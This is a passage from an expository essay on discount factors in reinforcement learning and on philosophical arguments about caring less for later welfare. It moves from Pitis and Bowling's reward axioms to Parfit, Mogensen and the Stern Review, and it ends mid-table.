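R. F. Meyer in 1976 and L. G. Epstein in 1983 derived almost the same formula as Pitis but concluded that the discount factor can't exceed 1. They assumed that the agent ranks trajectories (complete courses of events), that every conceivable trajectory has a utility, and that these utilities are bounded.

Suppose some action has a factor of 1.2. Repeating it forever must have a finite utility, so its reward must be 0. Putting the action ten times in front of a trajectory worth 1 gives a trajectory worth about 6.2, and putting it there fifty times gives one worth about 9,100. The utilities therefore have no bound, which contradicts the assumption.

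Pitis rejects the assumption that every trajectory needs a finite utility. The trajectory on which the walker never trips has probability zero, so its infinite total doesn't affect the value of any prospect. Pitis adds that an agent needn't have preferences about sequences that can't happen, such as a chess game in which a player moves the same pawn to e4 on every turn. If an agent can take an amplifying action only once, nobody can build Meyer and Epstein's sequence from it.

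Someone who insists that the utilities of all possible trajectories be bounded can reject the example of the tripping walker. The walker has a positive chance of staying up for any given number of steps, and the utility along such a run grows without limit. But the chess reply works even if utilities must be bounded, so that requirement is no reason to reject every factor above 1.

### One best policy, many discount factors

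A constant γ can still produce the right behaviour, as long as the agent follows its best policy. Let U*(s,a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and doing the best thing afterwards, and let U*(s′) be the best utility available from the next state. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis sets the reward to

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)].

Adding back γE[U*(s′)] gives U*(s,a), so every action has its correct value when the best policy follows it. On the cliff, where the best policy is to jump down as soon as possible, the rewards are:

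| Action | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Jump from the middle to the low path | 80 | 30 | −10 |
| Stay on the middle path | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Jump from the high to the middle path | 70 | 30 | −2 |
| Stay on the high path | 60 | 25 | −3 |

A walker with any of these columns jumps down to the low path at once, even with γ = 0, because the rewards already include what the future is worth. Someone who watches the walker follow the best policy can't tell which γ it uses.

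The difference matters once the best policy is no longer available. If a rockfall closes the low path, a walker on the high path should stay there, because staying is worth 50 and jumping to the middle path permanently is worth −2. But with γ = 0.9 and the rewards in the table, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −20, so the walker jumps. The other two columns lead to the same mistake.

Economists face the same problem when they study people's choices, as in the example of the mortgage borrower. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that economists usually fix γ at a plausible value. It shows that assumptions about what affects immediate payoffs generally narrow γ to a finite set of values. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead uses assumptions about the shape of the payoff function.

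### Factors that a designer chooses

Computer scientists were already using varying factors for practical reasons. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets γ vary from 0 to 1 depending on the state, the action and the next state. A programmer can then mark the end of a task by setting γ to 0 for one transition. The agent goes straight on to the next attempt, and what happens there doesn't affect how it evaluates its earlier decisions.

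This γ represents only the end of a task. In one of White's examples, a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, with a penalty for each step and larger penalties for turns. When the programmer sets γ to 0 at the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, then has to make heavily penalised turns, and its total is −8. With γ = 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it arrives facing a better direction and its total is −7.7. White chose the 0.1 to divide one journey into two easier problems, not to represent a 90 per cent chance that the journey ends at the pickup. This use of γ fits the computational reading.

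Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, gave varying factors a simpler foundation than Pitis had. They start with preferences over gambles between finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Under memorylessness, the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. The result is again a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition, and the multiplier may exceed 1.

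A stronger axiom, additivity, requires every multiplier to be 1. Roughly, it lets the agent improve each part of a trajectory separately and ignore the parts already settled. An agent with additive preferences can still act as though it discounts if its trajectory may end. When each step already has a chance T of being the last, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reproduce a discount factor γ by raising that chance to 1 − γ(1−T). With γ = 0.9, a 5 per cent chance becomes 14.5 per cent.

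### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, wanted to know which goals an agent can pursue by maximising a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that this covers everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues work with histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. For any histories A and B and any single step t, the agent must be indifferent between these gambles:

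- t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ), and otherwise B at once
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ), and otherwise A at once

Suppose t is an hour in a waiting room, A is a concert worth 90 and B is going home, worth 0. If γ = 1, both probabilities are one half. The agent doesn't mind whether the wait comes before the concert or before going home, even though it much prefers the concert. Both gambles give the same chance of waiting, so it makes no difference how unpleasant the hour is.

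If γ = 0.5, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The agent is indifferent between a 2/3 chance of the concert after an hour and a 1/3 chance of the concert now. Each adds 30 to its expected utility, because the hour's delay halves the concert's value but the delayed concert is twice as likely.

The axiom leads quickly to the usual formula. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. Indifference means that

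u(t then A)/(1+γ) = r(t)/(1+γ) + γu(A)/(1+γ)

and multiplying by 1+γ gives u(t then A) = r(t) + γu(A). Bowling and colleagues' Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if they have this form. The factor γ can be different for each t but must lie between 0 and 1.

Beliefs about stopping don't affect this γ, because the gambles already specify how likely each history is and where it ends. A patient agent might normally discount by half each hour because it expects an even chance of stopping in that hour. If it trusts the stated probabilities, it values the delayed concert at 2/3 × 90 = 60 and the immediate one at 30, so it isn't indifferent. It satisfies the axiom with γ = 1, and its chance of stopping belongs in its model of the world. An agent with γ = 0.5 in the axiom has a preference about the concert's delay itself, or some other attitude with the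 same effect.

The axioms also don't force an agent with an endless future to discount. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if its expected total reward is at least as high from some point on, much like the overtaking rule. This allows γ = 1 even if the totals grow forever. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this way of connecting policies with outcomes natural, but only one of several choices.

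### The agent's goal and its designer's

Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own goals from those of its designer, who may observe things the agent can't. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem gives the designer a reward function and a discount function. The designer can then multiply each reward by the right weight before the agent receives it.

Suppose the designer has γ = 0.9 and values three successive events at 10 each. The agent receives rewards that are already discounted, 10, 9 and 8.1, and only has to add them up. If it also discounted by 0.9, it would count the events as 10, 8.1 and 6.56, and would be more impatient than its designer wanted. The agent should therefore use γ = 1, even though its designer prefers sooner rewards.

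### Whether reason demands γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues present their axiom as a condition that goals must meet for rewards to represent them. Anyone defending it as a requirement of reason would have to show that violating it is a mistake.

Bowling and colleagues' axiom lets the discount factor vary, so a constant γ needs a further assumption. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, obtain a constant by requiring the indifference to hold with the same γ for every event. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom in the same way. Because the constant is an assumption in both papers, neither result gives an agent a reason to have one. The upper limit of 1 on the discount factor is also an assumption. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given their other four axioms, the axiom without this limit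 is equivalent to memorylessness.

Memorylessness isn't an obvious requirement of reason either. A tourist with two free afternoons may want to spend the second at the castle or the museum, whichever they didn't see on the first. Bowling and colleagues show that preferences like this break their axiom, because no γ can reverse a ranking. Abel and Ho describe a related result, that in any finite environment there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest step can express.

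We can restore memorylessness by including the past in the state, so that "at the hotel, having seen the castle" is a different state from "at the hotel, having seen the museum". Pitis gives a general method, which treats two histories as the same state only if the agent would have the same preferences about the future after both. This makes the condition easy to satisfy, though it may require infinitely many states. The condition therefore mostly restricts how we describe the agent's situation, not what the agent may reasonably want.

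An agent with several aims may not have a single γ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, discounted with a γ of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, discounted with a γ of 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then always working is worth 3.20, and playing for two days and then always working is worth 3.18. The person therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But if they repeat this calculation every day, they always play, which is worth only 1.00.

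Pitis proves that, in general, no consistent agent can combine aims with different discount factors using rewards that depend only on the present state and action. Suppose a person is planning whether to work or play tomorrow. Play is worth 0.5 and has a daily discount factor of 0.5, while work is worth 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Viewed from today, playing tomorrow adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so they plan to work. If they restart the discounting tomorrow, they will compare 0.5 with 0.3 and play instead. If they remember how long ago they made the plan, they can keep the original weights and work as planned, without the two aims having to share a discount factor. The two factors can't both be the person's chance of surviving another day, because that chance is the same for work and play.

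Other critics question the axioms that γ-indifference builds on. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these axioms exclude goals that an agent can't compare or measure on a common scale. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity to allow for an outcome so bad that no gain could justify the slightest chance of it. Utilities then become lists of numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority, and the discount factors can become matrices. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem but doubts that it covers the goals of living things. The paper takes their ultimate aim to be survival until they can reproduce.

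Temporal γ-indifference is best understood as describing one kind of preference. The tourist, the cliff walker and the agent with a risky total can all keep to their plans and follow expected utility theory without a constant γ, so an agent with a constant γ needs some other justification for it. A constant chance of stopping would provide one if the evidence supported it, and the agent's preferences could then satisfy the axiom with γ = 1. If the constant is a preference instead, the agent has to defend giving every kind of step the same effect on the value of what follows.

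## Arguments for and against caring less about later welfare

An agent with any constant γ can be consistent, and the axioms of expected utility don't rule out a preference for sooner, so critics have to argue that the preference is unreasonable in itself. They need separate arguments for people who give little weight to their own old age and people who give little weight to those living in the next century, because in the second case others bear the consequences.

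### The arbitrariness argument

The usual objection to discounting one's own later welfare is that timing itself doesn't matter. Sidgwick gave an early version of this objection when he argued that next year's feelings should matter as much as next minute's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls wrote that when something happens is "not in itself a rational ground" for caring more or less about it. He accepted that nearer benefits are often more certain and that people's capacity for enjoyment changes, but thought neither fact justifies choosing a smaller good merely because it is nearer.

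The philosophers Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan developed the objection in 2015, and Sullivan returned to it in a book in 2018. It can be put as follows:

1. A rational agent's preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences.
2. How soon an experience comes is an arbitrary difference.
3. An agent with a preference for sooner cares more about an experience because it comes sooner.
4. So a preference for sooner is irrational.

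A difference is arbitrary, in this sense, if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, considers whether the first premise would make it irrational to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. It wouldn't, because someone who prefers chocolate usually enjoys the taste more, and enjoyment is a reason. Similarly, someone who hates waiting has a reason to want things early, but the unpleasantness of the wait is part of the utility, not the discount.

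Greene, in *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, adds that the preference leaves people worse off. Suppose someone chooses one cookie now over two tomorrow just because it comes sooner. If tomorrow's cookies are certain to arrive and will taste as good, this person gets half the pleasure they could have had. Greene concludes that such a person prefers a life that is worse by their own standards because of an arbitrary distinction.

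That conclusion holds only if the person measures a life by its undiscounted total. Someone with a γ of 0.4 per day values two cookies tomorrow as much as 0.8 of a cookie now. They can agree that waiting would bring more pleasure but deny that they must choose the life with the most pleasure. So the lost pleasure adds little to the argument against impatience unless timing is arbitrary, which is the second premise.

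Derek Parfit tried to support that premise with the example of someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He thought this indifference irrational because it depends on when the pain occurs and not on what it is like. Podgorski replies that people often care about more than what a pain is like. For example, a parent cares more about their own child's pain than about exactly the same pain in a stranger's child.

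Podgorski describes a similar character, Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Most people would call this irrational. A defender of impatience could say that Monday is only a date, whereas nearness, like parenthood, is a relation to the person choosing. This distinguishes the two cases, but the defender still has to explain why nearness gives someone a reason to care more. Podgorski suggests that the case against every kind of time bias may depend on whether philosophers can explain what is wrong with Garfield.

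### Whether basic preferences can be mistaken

Many economists and some philosophers reject the first premise. David Hume held that reason can't condemn a preference unless it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose the wrong means to an end. On his view, preferring a smaller good for oneself to a greater one isn't contrary to reason, so neither is impatience.

Podgorski points out that someone who agrees with Hume can still criticise combinations of preferences. For example, a person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is incoherent. Sullivan describes the ban on arbitrary preferences as another basic requirement of coherence, but Podgorski disagrees because someone can prefer apples to oranges for no reason without contradicting anything else they want. The arbitrariness argument therefore requires the claim that preferences must be supported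 by reasons, which is a stronger demand than coherence.

Some cases make the stronger demand attractive. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson, who defend pure time preference, imagine someone who prefers a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. If the diner has no further reason, such as wanting an excuse to miss work, the preference seems irrational even to Lowry and Peterson. Anyone who agrees has given up Hume's position, but may still think that wanting a pleasure sooner is different from wanting to be ill, since the impatient person is at least choosing something good.

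Podgorski mentions that it can be rational to drink poison if one reasonably believes it is water. Similarly, someone might reasonably but wrongly believe that nearness matters, and be rational to act on that belief. The argument would then show that an impatient person is mistaken about their reasons, but not that they are irrational.

Greene thinks the dispute depends on whether one can criticise what people basically want. If so, impatience is an obvious thing to criticise, and γ should be 1 except to account for risk. If not, impatience is acceptable, but Greene sees no reason why a changing rate of impatience should then be worse than a constant one. Either way, a constant γ below 1 isn't a standard that everyone should meet. Greene suspects that economists settled on it as a compromise. Early economists such as Jevons disapproved of all impatience, but their successors stopped judging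 individual preferences and could only object to inconsistent ones.

### Whether anyone has a pure time preference

Callender has a different objection to the arbitrariness argument, which is that nobody's preferences depend on timing alone. Waiting makes a person older, brings them closer to death and changes what they can enjoy. To find a preference based only on timing, one would have to imagine creatures that don't age and don't know that life is finite. Callender doubts that rules for such creatures have much to do with how people should discount.

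In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham argue that norms for pure time preferences are useless to agents that make decisions, because anything that can deliberate also ages. An agent can deliberate only if it has records of the past, since otherwise it would have no idea what its actions might do. Such records depend on the local increase in entropy (roughly, disorder), which also makes things age.

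Greene replies that nearness can be one reason among several. If the diner likes the fish and chip shop because it is cheap and also because it might make them ill, the first reason does not make the second any better. Likewise, someone may want a cookie now partly because tomorrow's might be stale and partly because now is sooner. One can criticise the second reason without finding anybody who acts on it alone.

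In *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, Smartt (2021) adds that people can give too much weight to a consideration that does matter. Someone may want a free donut today because waiting a week would be unpleasant, but greatly overestimate how unpleasant it would be. Smartt argues that this preference is still arbitrary, even though it isn't purely about timing.

Smartt also denies that a norm fails because violations are hard to detect. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome, but mountaineering to staying at home. He can make these preferences look coherent by saying that staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down the mountains. If people could always redescribe their options like this, nobody would count as incoherent. One answer, which Smartt borrows from Jamie Dreier, is that there is a fact about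 what Maurice cares about, and redescribing his options doesn't change it.

These replies also work for a γ that combines a preference β with a chance of continuing s. Suppose an agent has an annual γ of 0.9 and believes it has a 0.95 chance of continuing. If the arbitrariness argument is sound, the agent should raise β to 1 and leave its belief alone, so that γ becomes 0.95. This holds even though the agent has never made a choice in which survival was certain.

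Callender's objection still raises a practical problem, because the agent has to know how much of its γ comes from each source. Greene accepts that psychologists haven't proved that nearness itself affects people's choices, but finds it plausible, and suggests that people may have evolved to treat nearness as a rough guide to probability. If so, someone who estimates the risk of waiting and also discounts out of this inherited impatience would be counting the same risk twice.

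Extending the preference to the past creates another puzzle. An agent with a γ of 0.5 per month gives a pleasure in two months a quarter of the weight of one now. If the same exponential curve extends into the past, a pleasure two months ago has four times the weight of one now. Miller and colleagues note that few people would expect to care about the past in this way. A defender can apply γ only to the future, but then has to explain why the curve should stop at the present.

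Podgorski is pessimistic about most existing arguments for and against time bias, and suggests that direct intuitions may be the best evidence. But people's intuitions differ. Miller and colleagues describe a study of when people would like to eat their favourite meal and the one they most dislike. On average, participants wanted the good meal soon and the bad one later. But large groups had no preference, and others wanted the reverse, perhaps because they enjoy looking forward to a treat and like to get unpleasant things over with.

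People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In one study, people rated how far they agreed with statements about their preferences, and most wanted their disliked meal to be in the past. In another, they moved a slider between yesterday and tomorrow, and the vast majority placed even the disliked meal in the future. Miller and colleagues suggest that the slider made people feel they could still avoid the meal. Because these intuitions change so easily, we can't use them to determine whether impatience is rational.

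### Weakening ties to one's later self

Parfit offered a reason to care less about one's distant future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes how memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits connect a person at one time with the same person at another. He calls this relation connectedness. It comes in degrees, unlike continuity, which is all or nothing and holds when a chain of strongly connected days links the two times. A woman of 80 may have forgotten most of what she did at 20 and changed most of her opinions, but she is fully continuous with her younger self.

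Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity both give people a reason for special concern about their own future. Because connectedness usually weakens over time, he concluded that people can rationally care less about their later selves. This discount depends on the loss of connectedness rather than on time itself. Someone who expected to change greatly next year and hardly at all afterwards should discount steeply over that year and very little more after it.

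A weaker tie to one's later self can produce the same weight as a chance of stopping, but the two are different. Suppose Anna is certain to be alive in 20 years but expects to keep only half of her present psychological connections. Beth expects to stay exactly as she is but has an even chance of dying first. Both give a benefit in 20 years half the weight of a benefit now. Anna knows she will receive the benefit, while Beth will get either all of it or nothing. A guarantee of survival would double the weight Beth gives the benefit without changing Anna's, whereas a drug that preserved memories and character would double only Anna's.

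In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that the standard version of Parfit's view leaves people open to exploitation because some connections last longer than others. In a deliberately unrealistic example, memories and character traits each make up half of a person's connections, and each day the person loses half of the remaining memories and a fifth of the remaining traits. The share of connections that remains is 0.650 after one day, 0.445 after two and 0.319 after three. Someone who weights later welfare by these shares multiplies by 0.68 for the second day of delay and by 0.72 for the third. The discount rate falls because durable connections make up a growing share of those that remain.

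The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that is unsure which of two risks it faces. The longer that agent survives, the more confident it becomes that it faces the lower risk, and so it keeps to its plans. Someone who discounts for connectedness learns nothing comparable from surviving another day. Tomorrow they will have new memories that will fade just as quickly, so they will apply the same weights again, counting from tomorrow.

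Ahmed gives a more extreme example of what can go wrong. Alice multiplies welfare by 0.2 for a one-day delay starting tomorrow, but by 0.8 for one starting the day after tomorrow. She expects 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, Alice gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, because her discount factor for that one-day delay is 0.8, which makes the 30 worth 24 on Wednesday. By Tuesday, her factor for the same delay is 0.2, so she gives up 40 units on Thursday, worth 8 on Wednesday, to get 10 on Wednesday. Together, the trades leave her 10 units worse off on each day.

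The loss is much smaller for someone who bases the discount on memories and traits. On Monday, that person would trade 20 units on Wednesday for 28 on Thursday, and on Tuesday they would trade the 28 back for 19.2, ending with 59.2 units instead of 60. This example assumes that people forget far faster than they do, so a real person might lose very little.

Adding a fixed weight for continuity doesn't remove the problem. As Ahmed explains, continuity then acts like a connection that never fades, so the discount rate falls even when the other connections all fade at the same speed. Alice could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient as she gets older, but Ahmed sees no reason why having lived longer should make someone care more about next week.

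Alice could instead weight each day by her confidence that she will still be continuous with the person who lives it. Ahmed shows that this can produce a constant discount factor. But that factor is then a chance of stopping, and it gives her no reason to discount a day she is certain to reach.

Someone who accepts Parfit's view can answer the charge of irrationality by saying that Alice's connections to the person she will be on Thursday differ between Monday and Tuesday, so her reasons for concern differ too. She is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree because they have different loyalties. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Alice would do better on both days if she could commit herself on Monday. Parfit's argument may therefore justify caring less about one's later self, but not acting on each day's weights while ignoring what one will want tomorrow.

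### Discounting other people's welfare

Neither people living 200 years from now nor people living 300 years from now will share memories with anyone alive today, so connectedness gives us no reason to favour the earlier group. Ramsey thought people discounted later enjoyments only because their imagination was weak, and most moral philosophers since have rejected discounting the welfare of later generations. Simon Caney compares such discounting to discrimination by race or gender, because being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less pressing.

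Even a modest constant discount rate has extreme effects over centuries. If welfare counts for 5 per cent less with each further year, so that γ is 0.95, one life now counts as much as 169 lives a century from now, or about 1.2 billion lives 408 years from now. Someone in 1618 who used this factor would have let more than a billion people die in 2026 to save one neighbour. It's hard to find anyone who would defend that choice, even among people who are happy to take 5 per cent off the weight of next year's welfare.

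This is a strong objection to a constant γ of 0.95, but not to every way of caring less about later people. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the view that closeness in time strengthens the duty to save people. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in another town in 70 years. The person can stop only one. Lloyd reports that many people think the person should stop the first. A constant discount of less than 0.3 per cent a year would be enough to support that answer.

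Opponents often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick, in which 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that two deaths can be equally bad even if the duty to prevent one is stronger. Frederick's respondents did seem to discount in their answers to other questions. The median respondent valued saving 100 lives this year as much as saving 324 lives in 100 years, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.988. 54 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more people.

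Frederick warned that merely offering people such a choice may suggest that they ought to discount. Respondents may also have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century later. If so, their answers partly reflected a belief about risk. Lloyd accepts that one survey can't support firm conclusions.

Ramsey's explanation is also less convincing for strangers than for oneself. People may picture their own old age dimly because they would rather not think about it. But a stranger in 70 years needn't be harder to imagine than a stranger today, especially for someone who assumes little will have changed by then. Lloyd cites one study in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about public policy, and another that found no relation between the two. A person's γ for their own life may therefore be a poor predictor of the γ they would choose for society.

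Lloyd compares closeness in time to friendship or shared nationality, which many people think create special duties. People who live at about the same time can influence many of the same future events, and Lloyd argues that this gives them stronger duties to one another. Critics could accept that friends have special duties and still doubt that merely being able to influence the same events creates a bond. The argument is most persuasive to people who already share Lloyd's intuition about the missiles.

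### Partiality between generations

The economist Nicholas Stern, who rejects pure time preference, wrote that only one ethical argument for it has some force: people may care more about their children than about their more distant descendants. Mogensen examines this argument in detail and defends a version of it in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019).

Mogensen first replies to Caney that a man can care more about his wife than about other people without thinking that she has a higher moral status or expecting everyone else to put her first. His reason comes from his relationship to her. Similarly, the present generation could care most about the next one, whose members are its children, and less about each generation after that, without thinking that later people matter less in themselves.

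Parfit raised two objections to using family ties to justify an ordinary discount rate, and repeated them in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, his 1992 article with Tyler Cowen. The first is that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. A person may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, but may not poison a stranger's child to save money.

Mogensen finds it hard to believe that relationships make no difference to how wrong it is to harm someone. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one person, but would think it far worse to divert it towards their own child. Mogensen adds that large policies change who is born. In a few centuries, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under a different climate policy. On some accounts, the policy hasn't harmed these people, because they aren't worse off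 than they would otherwise have been. Lloyd leaves open whether the duty not to harm and the duty to help should have the same discount.

Parfit's second objection is that people owe some concern even to strangers and shouldn't give their own descendants less. Special concern for family is added to this minimum, and only the added part can fade. For example, a stranger might have a weight of 1 and a child a weight of 10, with the extra 9 halving each generation. The table compares this with a constant factor of 0.55 per generation, which also gives grandchildren a weight of 5.5.

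| Generation | Fading addition | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| First (children) | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Third | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Fifth | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.02 | 0.05 |

With the constant factor, the fifth generation of descendants counts for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this objection to a constant rate and uses it to test proposals. At 1.5 per cent a year, the rate the economist William Nordhaus used in his work on climate change, a descendant in 500 years has 1/1,710 of the weight of someone alive now. Anyone who justified that weight by family ties would have to value a gain for one of their own people above the same gain for 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this favours one's own people too much.

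Partiality toward family also gives no reason to favor present strangers over future ones. Much of the damage from climate change, for example, will fall on poor countries, and many people in rich countries are no more closely related to the present inhabitants of those countries than to the future ones.

Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have reasons that none of its members has. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save any two of them, but only by acting together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Yet together they seem to have most reason to save their own two children. Similarly, if everyone alive today acts together on climate change, everyone in the next generation is the child of someone in the group.

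The example is persuasive, but two mothers who can coordinate are very different from eight billion people who can't easily make decisions together. Mogensen leaves open whether the group consists of people or states, and whether it is an agent at all. Treating humanity as one family also doesn't justify a steeper discount. If we discovered humans on another planet, they would be strangers, but Mogensen doesn't think their existence should affect how much we may discount our descendants' welfare.

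Mogensen also distinguishes partiality we may show from partiality we must show. A parent may, but need not, buy their child an expensive present when buying a cheaper one would leave money to help children in extreme poverty. Some partiality towards nearer descendants may be a duty, but Mogensen thinks most of it is optional. A government that discounted less would therefore not be neglecting its own generation's children.

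### The argument from excessive sacrifice

Many economists defend discounting because, without it, tiny gains that last long enough could justify huge sacrifices now. Suppose a policy reduces the present generation's welfare by 1,000 units and raises welfare in every later year by 0.01 units. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds the loss after 100,000 years, and if the future is endless, it would eventually exceed any finite loss. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, all the gains together are worth only about 0.67 units.

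Koopmans gave another version in 1967, which he called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Someone who lives forever and earns interest on their savings can always have a bigger splurge by waiting another year. If they don't discount, they will always choose to wait, so they never spend anything. Greene says this might justify a very slight preference for sooner, but only for someone who lives forever. Even then, the preference would just be a device for choosing a date when no date is best, and wouldn't imply that later pleasures matter less.

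Kenneth Arrow put a number on the sacrifice. His argument uses a formula that economists trace to Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the return an investment must earn to be worthwhile, δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the growth rate of consumption. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Suppose investments always earn r and society saves a fixed share s of its income. Consumption then grows at a rate of s × r. Substituting this for g gives

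s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With δ = 0, the best share of income to save is 1/η. If η is 1.5, society should save two thirds of its income forever. Mogensen quotes Arrow, who called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation.

The table gives the best share for a return of 5 per cent a year.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1.5 | 67% | 47% |
| η = 2 | 50% | 35% |
| η = 4 | 25% | 18% |

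If η is 1.5, discounting at 1.5 per cent still leaves a demanding target of 47 per cent. Lowering the target to 25 per cent would require a δ of about 3.1 per cent, which would give people living a century from now less than 5 per cent of the weight of people alive today.

Raising η to 4 has the same effect on saving without any pure time preference. Later generations will be richer if the economy grows, so an extra pound will do less for them. Mogensen mentions this reply, which Hilary Greaves discusses in a 2017 survey, and adds that assumptions about technical progress matter. If new technology will make later people rich whatever we save, we have less reason to save for them.

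However, anyone who used a high η to avoid large sacrifices for posterity would face large sacrifices for the poor today. With η = 4, an extra pound does 16 times as much good for someone who consumes half as much as you.

Parfit answered the argument differently. He thought that people who discount to avoid excessive sacrifice actually believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that later benefits matter less. A limit on sacrifice and a discount rate can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a cheap measure now would prevent a disaster in 500 years. The measure would fall within any plausible limit on sacrifice, but a 1.5 per cent discount rate would divide its benefit by 1,710, which might not leave enough to justify the cost.

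Parfit's answer seems right, because setting a limit directly is more accurate than approximating it with γ, but deciding where to set the limit is hard. Partiality between generations doesn't rule out large sacrifices by people today either. On Mogensen's view, the weight of later people plausibly never falls below about 1/500, so a large enough future population could outweigh the present one.

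### Whether any defence supports a constant yearly factor

The defences that give a reason for discounting don't support a constant γ. Psychological connections fade at different speeds, and concern for descendants can't fall below concern for strangers. Lloyd reaches the same conclusion about closeness in time, because our general duty to save people holds at any distance.

Making the constant rate very small only postpones the difficulty. With a γ of 0.99 per year, one life now outweighs a billion lives after about 2,060 years. With 0.999, it takes about 20,700 years. Lloyd thinks that no delay is long enough to justify choosing one person over a billion, so the weight of a later life must level off above zero. One function that does this is

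D(t) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94ᵗ.

The weight falls by 3 per cent in the first year, as it does with a constant γ of 0.97. After ten years it is 0.77, compared with 0.74 under the constant γ, and after a century it is 0.50, compared with 0.05.

James Wilson points out that a health service with a fixed budget could save more people in total if it waited ten years for an expensive drug's patent to expire. He calculates that pure time preference would justify buying the drug now only at a rate of at least 3 per cent a year, and he rejects such a rate because it would make benefits a century from now almost worthless. Lloyd replies that the rate could be 3 per cent at first and fall later. A health service could then put today's patients first without ignoring people in the next century.

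If the discount function restarts at each new date, later decision-makers will sometimes want to change earlier plans. Mogensen doesn't think this matters much for a society, because its members change and each generation has its own children to care about. Lloyd argues that even one person's duties can change predictably. For example, a man who knows that he will be widowed and remarry may have a reason to commit money now to his present wife's museum, even though he will later owe more to his second wife's cancer research.

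A bare preference for nearness depends only on delay, so it could still have a constant γ. But someone with this preference can't explain it by weakening ties or family loyalty, so their only answer to the arbitrariness argument is that basic preferences need no reasons. That answer is easier to accept when the later welfare is their own than when it is someone else's.

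## The chance of human extinction as a discount rate

Most people who reject pure time preference still accept one reason for society to discount later welfare: nobody may be alive to enjoy it. If humanity has a constant chance M of dying out each year, the yearly discount factor γ is 1−M. A person born in 200 years matters as much as anyone living now, and their welfare gets less weight only because humanity may die out before then.

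### The Stern Review's 0.1 per cent

In the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, written for the British government in 2006, Nicholas Stern and his team discounted welfare by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that a catastrophe would wipe out humanity.

At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 0.905, so the rate implies a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction within 100 years. Higher rates imply far more danger if they represent nothing but extinction:

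| Discount rate for welfare | Implied chance of extinction within a century | Implied average future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
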